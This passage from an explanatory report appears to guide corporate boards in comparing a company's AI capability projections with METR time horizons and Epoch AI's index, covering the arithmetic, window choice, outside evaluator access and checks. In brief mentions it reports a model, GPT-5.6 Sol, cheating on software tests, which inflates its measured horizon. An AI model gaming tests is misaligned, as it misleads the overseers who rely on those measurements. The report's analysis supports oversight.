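Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the AECI scores were not the main reason for METR's conclusion and only seemed to be because Anthropic had redacted so much of the other evidence. METR also said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of METR's judgement, but it doesn't rebut Ord's reading of the scores, and outsiders have to take the redacted evidence on trust.

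dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found a similar pattern. In one version, scores jump at Mythos Preview and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. In another, the new slope begins ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to make use of the model, and the ratio is 1.69. These are quick reanalyses of a published chart, by someone without access to the data behind it. They do show that a jump followed by a smaller change of slope fits the visible scores well. METR had argued against a jump on its own, with no later acceleration.

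METR's finding on training compute weakens Ord's explanation without ruling it out. If compute did not grow faster than before, Mythos Preview may not have received an unusually large amount for its date. dprkay suggests that the finding could still be consistent with a jump if METR meant only that compute did not cause the later change of slope, or if Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and the Opus models released after it were below the trend.

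A separate trend through the Opus models alone rises by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year for the larger Mythos models. At those rates the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models, so one of the rates probably won't last. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were partly catching up by learning from the outputs of the stronger ones. He tentatively concludes that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently.

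Scores from more models will help separate these explanations, because each explanation implies different scores. Starting from an earlier rate of 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies a gain of about 28 points over the next year, while a ratio of 1.4 implies 21. That seven-point difference should be visible after a year, even with wide error bars, but after three months it would be less than two points. A board that can't wait a year has to decide using evidence that fits both explanations.

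### What a public series would have missed

A director who relied on Epoch AI's main trend in late summer 2026 would have seen a straight line since September 2024. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025. The unreleased models explain only part of the difference, since including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Adding every other developer's models lowered it from 1.9 to 1.4. In these calculations, including other developers' models therefore hid more of Anthropic's acceleration than leaving out the unreleased models did.

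Directors can partly fix this without anyone's permission by having staff fit a trend to their own company's models in the public data. The result would be less certain than METR's, because public benchmarks include few tests that are hard enough for the newest models. Directors also could not tell whether a change in the trend came from AI, new staff or a larger training run.

METR needed internal records and interviews for that, and it got them because Anthropic agreed. Anthropic also decided which topics the interviews would exclude and which evidence the public could read. If Anthropic had refused access, METR could not have calculated 1.97 from the private August figures, and readers would have had only the statement that the acceleration was less than a factor of two.

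Even with Anthropic's cooperation, the check was slow. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but the public didn't learn this until 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic's directors could ask management for the 100-page report as METR had submitted it, without waiting for the public version of METR's evidence.

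## Calculate the gap and record it

METR needed eleven weeks and extensive access to check Anthropic's rate of progress, but a board's staff can do a simpler comparison in an afternoon with public data and one formula. The example here uses METR's published time horizons and an invented company, whose figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

In February 2026, the invented company's management tells the board that its best model in November 2026 will have a 50% time horizon of 50 hours. The staff want to know how far this is from METR's trend. Management's figure and the trend's value for November are both still forecasts, so the staff have to repeat the comparison when measurements arrive.

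### Save the data and choose the window

METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, lists changes by date, and separates Time Horizon 1.0 from 1.1. Staff should save the data file, the code, the download date and the latest listed change. Otherwise, two board papers could both cite METR's 2026 figures but use different numbers, because METR corrected the values in March.

The example uses the table METR released in January 2026. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a time horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729).

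The staff then choose a *fitting window*, the range of release dates whose models determine the trend line. METR gives doubling times for windows that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The staff choose 2023, with a doubling time of 130.8 days, because it needs no values from the older version and is the only one of the three for which METR gives an interval in version 1.1 (107 to 161 days). Neither reason depends on what management projected. The staff write down the choice and the date before anyone does the calculation.

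The window matters just as much for a claim that progress has sped up. According to Infobae, METR cautioned in its assessment of Anthropic that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a normal pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

### From hours to months

To project the series, multiply the starting horizon by two for every doubling time that passes:

projected horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

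At one doubling every 130.8 days, a year contains 2.79 doublings. Since 2^2.79 is about 6.9, the reference value for November 2026 rises from 320 minutes to 2,214 minutes, or about 37 hours.

The gap in months comes from asking how long the reference series would take to cover the difference:

gap = doubling time × log₂(internal figure / reference)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so log₂(8) is 3. Management's 50 hours are 1.36 times the reference, and log₂(1.36) is 0.44, or 0.44 of a doubling. Multiplying by 130.8 days gives 57 days, or 1.9 months. The gap is positive, so management expects to be 1.9 months ahead of the trend. A negative gap would mean that management expects slower progress than the trend, which should worry a board more if the company uses the projection to schedule its safeguards.

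The other two windows give very different answers.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Reference for November 2026 | Gap for a projection of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 2.6 months behind |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 1.9 months ahead |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 8.9 months ahead |

At the middle rate, the lowest and highest references are 9.7 months apart, about five times the gap the staff calculated.

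Even with the window fixed, the reference is uncertain. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, the reference would fall by 3.9 months of progress, and if it were at the top, the reference would rise by 5.1 months. The interval for the doubling time adds two to three months in each direction. If the two errors are treated as unrelated, which is only roughly right, the gap is somewhere between four months behind and six months ahead, so the staff can't distinguish management's projection from the trend.

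Mismatched dates can also cause an error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* plots each model at its public release date, but a company may project when a model will finish training. Suppose the invented company's model will be ready in November and go on sale in February 2027. It should be compared with METR's trend in February, three months later, which puts the company 1.1 months behind the trend instead of 1.9 months ahead.

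The record should give the gap in hours as well as months, because a large disagreement can look small when expressed in months. Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models complete reliably in real research. At a doubling time of 131 days, growth by a factor of 33 takes less than 22 months. If performance on real tasks improves more slowly than the series, as Naam argues, that figure also understates how long the company would need to close the gap.

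### The same calculation with index points

Epoch AI's index rises in a roughly straight line, so the calculation needs no logarithm:

gap in months = 12 × (internal score − reference score) / points gained per year

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the reference for November 2026, 15 months later, is 168.75. If the invented company projects 171.75, its projection is 3 points ahead of the reference. At the same rate, 3 points is a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months. Across Epoch AI's range of 13 to 18 points a year, the same 3 points is between 2.0 and 2.8 months.

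GPT-5 is a convenient starting point because it is one of the index's two anchor models, so new benchmark results can't change its score, although they can still change the scores of the models used to fit the rate.

The same three points represent less time when progress is faster. At 29 points a year, the rate dprkay used for Anthropic's recent models, they amount to about five weeks. A board paper that gives a gap in months therefore has to state the rate used to convert it from points.

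Lewis disputes that equal steps on the scale mean equal progress, so if a public model has reached the same score, staff should instead count the months since it did.

### Checking the projection against later results

The first results arrived long before November. This table compares the three trend lines with METR's measurements of the leading models, in whole months from November 2025.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
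|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 88.6 days | 11 hours | 18 hours | 93 hours |
| Doubling every 130.8 days | 9 hours | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 7 hours | 9 hours | 19 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | See below |

The February measurement was above all three lines, but its interval (5 to 66 hours, according to Lee) contains all of them. The Mythos Preview result is stronger evidence that the two slower lines were too low. That evidence is still thin because only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

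All three projections had passed 16 hours by November, so version 1.1 could no longer test any of them. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", adds the longer tasks needed to test the projections. But its time horizons belong to a new data version. Before comparing one with the 37-hour reference, staff need a value on the new tasks for Opus 4.5 or another model from the January table, and should restart the projection from that value. The update's MCI scores are not in hours, so they can't be used in the formula. Newsroom America reported continued exponential growth, but this doesn't favour any of the three projections, since all of them are exponential.

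Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's own comparisons at 80% success imply only about six to nine hours, so Todd's figure is probably closer to a 50% horizon. That would put it near the middle line, but it can't confirm that line because Todd converted an index score into hours, and the score came from a developer.

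### How far past extrapolations missed

A board can judge how much to trust a one-year projection by making one from old data and comparing it with the later measurement. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. Twelve months at that rate gives 2.7 hours for February 2026, or 3.3 hours if the starting point is the model's revised value of 60 minutes. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, well above both projections.

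At the old rate, going from 3.3 to 12 hours should have taken another 13 months. The measurement is uncertain, and the true error could be anywhere from 4 to 30 months, but even the bottom of the interval, 5 hours, is above the projection. This error arose within one year and is much larger than the invented company's 1.9-month gap.

A shorter window would have given a much closer projection. In version 1.0, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives about 10 hours for February 2026. But METR calculated that rate with models from 2025, some of which came out well after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fair test uses only the data available when someone made the projection. In March 2025, a careful reader had only the paper's remark that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. That was a reason to show the board a second, faster line, but not enough to calculate it precisely.

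Ten months of new data also moved the projected dates earlier. The 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and arrived at a date between late 2028 and early 2031. When the projection starts from Opus 4.5 instead, the three windows give dates of about February 2027, September 2027 and the summer of 2028, all before the original range.

The capability index did better in a similar test. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by 15.5 points a year. Starting from GPT-5, that rate predicts a score of 167 for September 2026, exactly what Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra. One accurate prediction is not much evidence that the index is easier to extrapolate. Epoch AI had fitted its rate only to models released after progress sped up in 2024, while METR's seven-month trend covered the years on both sides of the change. With Epoch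 AI's slower rate from before 2024, about 8 points a year, the prediction would also have been off by about a year.

Expert forecasts have not been a dependable substitute for the trend. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its forecasters had expected benchmark trends to slow down if anything, and Daniel Kokotajlo had put the probability of the acceleration that occurred at about 4%. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi thinks they should have changed their views months earlier, since the companies were already reporting faster progress.

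Whether the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, looks too cautious or too bold also depends on the measure. Lifland calculates that if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario had models completing months-long tasks by now, far beyond Todd's 30 to 40 hours. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could argue for either conclusion.

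### Joining two versions of a series

When a publisher changes its tests, staff can link the old and new versions using models measured on both. METR's January table has seven such models.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | New value / old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
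| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

No single factor converts the whole series, because values fell for the weak models and rose for the strong ones. For a projection about a strong model, staff should use only the models closest to it. The values for the five models from 2025 rose by an average of 23% (geometric mean). If the invented company had projected 20 hours under version 1.0, the equivalent under version 1.1 would be about 25 hours. The smallest and largest of the five ratios give 21 and 31 hours.

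The conversion also adds uncertainty. At the middle rate, the five ratios correspond to shifts of 0.4 to 2.7 months, so the join alone could create or remove a gap of 1.9 months. Staff should add this range to the uncertainty in the record.

METR's trial of the new software on the old tasks shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270 when only the software changed, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. Without the middle value, a reader would see only an 11% rise and miss that two changes had partly cancelled out. Random variation between runs also contributed to both differences.

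METR joined its own two versions more simply, by carrying over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. This assumes that those models would have got the same results on the new tasks. That is plausible because they could do only very short tasks, and all the additions came from HCAST, whose shortest tasks take about a minute. Doing the same for GPT-4 would have been wrong, because its horizon fell by a third or more between versions.

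A correction to the whole method is easier to handle, as long as staff know where the internal figure came from. Suppose METR's March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the maximum of 20%, from 320 minutes to 256. With the same doubling time, the November reference drops from 37 hours to about 30. If management calculated its 50-hour projection as a multiple of Opus 4.5's horizon, the projection drops to 40 hours and the gap stays at 1.9 months. If the 50 hours came from the company's own test results and the correction doesn't apply to them, the gap grows to 3.3 months. Staff can prepare for this by recording each projection both in hours and as a multiple of a named public model's horizon.

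### When to retire a series

A version can become obsolete quickly. When METR released version 1.1, it warned that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. A little over three months later, it issued its notice about values above 16 hours. The previous version had the same weakness because most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR noted in its February progress report.

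The publisher's warning is one reason to stop using a version for new models, but staff can often see the problem earlier by converting the measurement's interval into months. At the middle rate, the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 3.9 months below the estimate to 5.1 months above it. For Opus 4.6, released about three months later, it runs from 5.4 months below to 10.6 months above. If the board would act on a gap of six months, the measurement of Opus 4.6 is already too imprecise to detect one reliably.

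The board can therefore decide in advance that a version stops being the main reference once its interval is wider than the gap that would change a decision. Staff should keep the old version to check past projections, and start using the replacement while some current models still have values in both. If they wait until the old version can't measure any current model, they will have to link the two versions using old models, and the ratios for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that old models can be poor substitutes for new ones.

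### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to choose the window or the series after seeing the result. In the example, changing only the window can move the 50-hour projection from 2.6 months behind the trend to 8.9 months ahead of it. All three windows come from METR, so each version of the claim would look well sourced. Staff can still justify changing the window later, for instance when there is good evidence of a break in the trend, but they should then report the gap under both windows and explain the change.

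People also compare a 50% horizon with an 80% one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Using one as the internal figure and the other as the reference produces a gap of almost 15 months, even though both describe the same model. The two measures can also suggest different trends. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but at 80% it was about level with older models.

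A third error is to read a lower bound as an estimate. Suppose the invented company had measured 32 hours for its own model in April 2026 and compared it with Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours". The formula gives a lead of one doubling, or 4.3 months. But if Mythos Preview's true horizon is longer than 16 hours, the company's lead is smaller, and it may be behind. The correct entry is "at most 4.3 months ahead". Staff should also keep lower bounds out of a trend fit that treats every point as exact, because entering 16 hours for a model whose true horizon is 40 hours would make recent progress look slower than it was.

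### The board record

The record should let someone who was not involved repeat the calculation a year later. For the invented company, it could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company's best model in November 2026 will have a 50% time horizon of 50 hours, or 9.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.5 (management, February 2026) |
| Series | METR's time horizons at 50% success |
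| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, data from January 2026, before the March correction; copy saved with the code |
| Window | Models released since 2023, chosen before the calculation |
| Gap | 1.9 months ahead (50 hours against 37) |
| Uncertainty | About 4 months behind to 6 months ahead; the other windows give 2.6 months behind and 8.9 months ahead |
| Explanation | None yet, because the gap is within the uncertainty |
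| Owner | A named member of the risk staff, who will repeat the comparison in November 2026 |
| Independent checker | A named internal auditor, who reran the calculation from the saved copy |

Staff should never overwrite an entry. When METR issued its correction in March, the owner would have added a second entry with the new version and gap, and left the first in place. Directors could then see how much of any later change in the gap came from METR's revision and how much from management changing its projection.

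The explanation field can stay empty when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty, because any explanation could just be an account of noise. If the gap is larger, the owner should enter a first explanation and the evidence that would show it to be wrong.

The owner should not be one of the forecasters, and the checker should report to someone other than the owner. Rerunning the calculation catches mistakes in arithmetic and in the choice of version, but not a poor internal estimate. So the checker also needs to see how management arrived at 50 hours, and the record should show whether they did.

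METR's right to disclose redactions at Anthropic is a useful model for that statement. An internal checker can similarly tell the board what management withheld and whether the conclusion depends on it.

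## Find out why the figures disagree

When a gap is larger than its uncertainty, the owner of the record has to explain it. It makes sense to start with causes that staff can check from saved data and end with those that require the company's internal records. Otherwise, a company could spend months arguing about whether benchmarks resemble real work when the gap arose because someone compared a 50% horizon with an 80% one.

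| Possible cause | Evidence that would confirm it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different units or versions | The gap disappears when both figures use the same success rate, data version and date | The board's staff |
| A test at its ceiling | The model fails almost none of the hardest tasks, and harder tasks bring the figures together | Whoever runs the test |
| Different harness, token budget or rule on cheating | The same model's result changes when it runs under the other side's settings | The company's test team and the outside body |
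| Unreleased models | The gap disappears when the internal figure covers only public models | The company |
| Different domain | The figures agree on tasks of the same kind | Both, in their results for each task |
| A real difference between tests and work | The same model does much worse on real tasks of the same kind and length, under the same scoring | The company, in its records of agents' work |

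A small gap in OpenAI's November figures shows how the early checks work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI has measured 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference of 2.4 points a year is about two months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. The two periods start most of a year apart, so the first check offers an explanation. Epoch AI's estimate from December 2025 also had an interval of 13 to 18 points, which contains both rates, so OpenAI's staff could reasonably stop checking there. If the gap were larger, they would next look at the tests, because OpenAI's version includes some of its own, and at whether the calculation includes unreleased models.

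### The first five checks

Staff can check units and versions in an afternoon by recalculating the gap with matching definitions. They should also check whose working time each figure measures. A task that takes someone new to a project an hour may take the person who built it a few minutes, and this difference matters a great deal for OpenAI's data.

The figures may disagree because one test is too easy to measure how good the newest models are. If it's the outside test, a company with a harder internal test will seem further ahead than it is. If it's the internal test, the company will seem further behind. To check for this, staff should ask how many of the longest tasks the model failed. An interval that extends well past the longest task is another clue. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end that Lee gives is more than twice the length of the longest task in METR's set.

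To check the harness, the company's test team can take a released model that METR has already measured and run it on the same tasks with the company's own setup. If METR lists four hours for that model and the company gets six, the setup accounts for a factor of 1.5. If the company's internal figure for its newest model is twice the reference, only a factor of 1.33 then remains to be explained. The correction can vary between models, though. When METR changed its own software, some horizons rose and others fell. The team should therefore choose a model similar to the new one and match METR's token limit and treatment of cheating. The treatment of cheating alone moved GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11 hours to over 270.

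Next, staff can recalculate the internal figure without unreleased models. Only the company can do this, since METR lists only public models on its page and may leave some out. In Anthropic's case, adding internal models raised the estimated acceleration modestly, from about 1.7 to 1.9.

To check whether the figures disagree because they cover different domains, staff need results for each task, or at least for each type of task. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and maths, so a company that tests how well its models plan experiments could see slower progress than the index shows, and both figures could be right. If the gap persists when staff compare only similar tasks, they have to consider whether models do worse in real work than in tests.

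### Success rates from OpenAI's own research

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) succeed on their own at research tasks from its staff. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These are real assignments, so nobody had prepared a scoring rule for them. In an earlier edition, published in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for November, according to Naam,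 so staff shouldn't join the two editions into one series.

The November rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines three rates that OpenAI highlighted with two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
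| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar also gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, the success rates in the table average 52%. If monitoring grows to three-quarters of the tasks, the average rises to about 66% without any improvement in the models. Changes in delegation can also make the success rates understate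 progress. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, and harder assignments within each length band would lower the success rates for those bands.

The rates also leave out most of the work that researchers keep for themselves, such as high-level planning, which was still a minimal share of agents' output in August. Some successes may be less complete than they look, because agents' finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

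### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. His comparison has three steps.

1. Convert a model's index score into an 80% time horizon, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index.
2. Find the length of real task at which a company's agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam puts this at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google.
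3. Divide the first figure by the second. The result is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Multiplying back gives first-step horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Public data allow a rough check of the OpenAI value. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 17 points or 3.4 doublings higher, so the rule gives it a 50% horizon of about 38 hours. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as was typical in METR's first paper, its 80% horizon is about 7.5 hours.

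Google's nine-minute figure comes from the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists that model's card as updated on 13 October 2026. Naam describes Google's chart as very similar to OpenAI's, but Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The nine-minute figure is also Naam's reading of the data. Before using it, a board's staff should find out how Google scored the tasks and estimated their length.

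### How well the multiples hold up

Staff can test the second step by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's rates. In this example, the rates sit at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their bands on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
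| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck. He first adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use. The calculation here makes no such adjustment, and it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes, so small changes matter. If 10% of the tasks were impossible for anyone, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam says his main conclusions survive this kind of uncertainty.

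The first step is an extrapolation too. No model has a measured 80% horizon near 8.8 hours. The highest on Naam's version of METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR has few tasks long enough to measure much beyond that. Comparing those four hours with OpenAI's 16 minutes gives a factor of 15, which is probably too low for OpenAI's newest models because they should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview. But it shows that almost four of the roughly five doublings in the factor of 33 don't depend on the index.

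The discrepancy also depends on the success rate, and a different choice roughly halves it even with the same data. At 50%, the extrapolated 38 hours is about 17 times OpenAI's calculated horizon of just over two hours.

The largest uncertainty is whose working speed the hours are based on. METR times skilled people who don't know the project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, four of METR's hours could equal as little as 24 of OpenAI's minutes, only 1.5 times the 16 minutes in Naam's comparison. If experts are three times as fast, the factor would be five. Naam knows about the tenfold estimate and replies that his gaps are much larger. That is true of the gaps of 33 and 41, but not clearly true of the part that rests on measured horizons.

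The tasks and scoring differ too. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a vague request and expect to clarify it later, so a classifier has to infer what would have counted as success. To separate these effects, someone would have to score the same model on both kinds of task under one rule, using human times from people with the same experience.

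Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The calculated 80% horizon also grew slowly, from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. The calculated 50% horizon, however, grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. Success rates improved proportionally more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the curve and slows the growth of the 80% horizon. Progress at work therefore looks slow or fast depending on which success rate is used. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about two years at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. The 50% values are more reliable here because they are closer to the task lengths OpenAI reported.

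### Replies to the argument, and what survives

METR acknowledged part of Naam's argument before he made it. It described its tasks as cleaner than real jobs and limited its finding about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. Naam credits METR with working on the problem, and says *AI 2027* also forecast that AI would take longer to master real tasks than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length.

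Those who expect rapid progress can also answer that a constant gap soon stops mattering. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Thezvi writes, in discussing the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen. The argument that the gap stops mattering works only if performance on real tasks keeps growing as fast as performance on the benchmarks, and OpenAI's figures don't show whether it will.

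A stronger reply is that agents can speed up research without succeeding 80% of the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent has a 46% chance of doing it, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first saves about an hour on average. In one of OpenAI's surveys, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a 2024 model. A 16-minute horizon is therefore compatible with METR's judgement that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. That judgement is itself disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

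An experiment with open-ended research supports Naam's view that benchmarks miss something important. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly abandoned these on the basis of poor or artificial data. When an AI reviewer pointed out faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

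Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also used models older than GPT-6 Astra. The experiment shows that those models had weak research judgement, but it can't confirm a multiple of 33 or 41.

People often read a time horizon as the length of task a model can take on, but Naam's evidence is good enough to rule out that use for a company's own work. If METR measures 12 hours for a model, directors should not expect researchers to be able to hand it their own 12-hour tasks. The exact multiples depend too much on the success rate and on whose hours one counts to be used as conversion factors, and seven months of data is too little to establish that the gap is widening. To check a projection of what agents will accomplish inside the company, the board should rely mainly on internal success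 rates and ask how the company scored them.

### What the board can ask for

If these checks don't fully explain the gap, the board can ask management to rerun the test on the outside body's harness. The request should name the model version, the token limit, the rule on cheating and at least one public model to run alongside it. If the public model's score is far from its published one, the company hasn't reproduced the outside setup, and the new model's result isn't comparable.

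Directors can also request results for every unreleased model that is better than the company's best public one, including results on public benchmarks that can be linked to outside measurements. They should ask for the date each model became available to staff, so that they don't mistake a delayed release for slow progress.

When test results disagree with results from real work, the most useful request is for a random sample of real tasks, with people checking the classifier's verdicts and time estimates. With 200 tasks, the sampling error in the success rate is at most about seven percentage points. The sample should include tasks with uncertain outcomes, because OpenAI's September method excluded them and agents may fail at them more often. Staff should report success with and without human help.

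An outside evaluator can investigate the disagreement more credibly than the company's own team, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that organisations like METR get access only at the companies' discretion. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation. Anthropic says that six people from METR can visit its offices and talk to its researchers much as its own employees do. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. Directors at these companies can ask evaluators who already have access to investigate the specific gap, and can ask to see the findings before management redacts anything for publication.

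Each request needs a deadline. METR takes one or two weeks to measure a single model and took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, so a board might allow a month for a rerun and three months for a full outside assessment. If a release decision is due sooner, the answer has to arrive before that decision. Until the answer arrives, the board can require management to plan its safeguards around whichever figure implies the greater risk. This gives management a reason to answer quickly, because leaving the gap unexplained no longer makes release easier.
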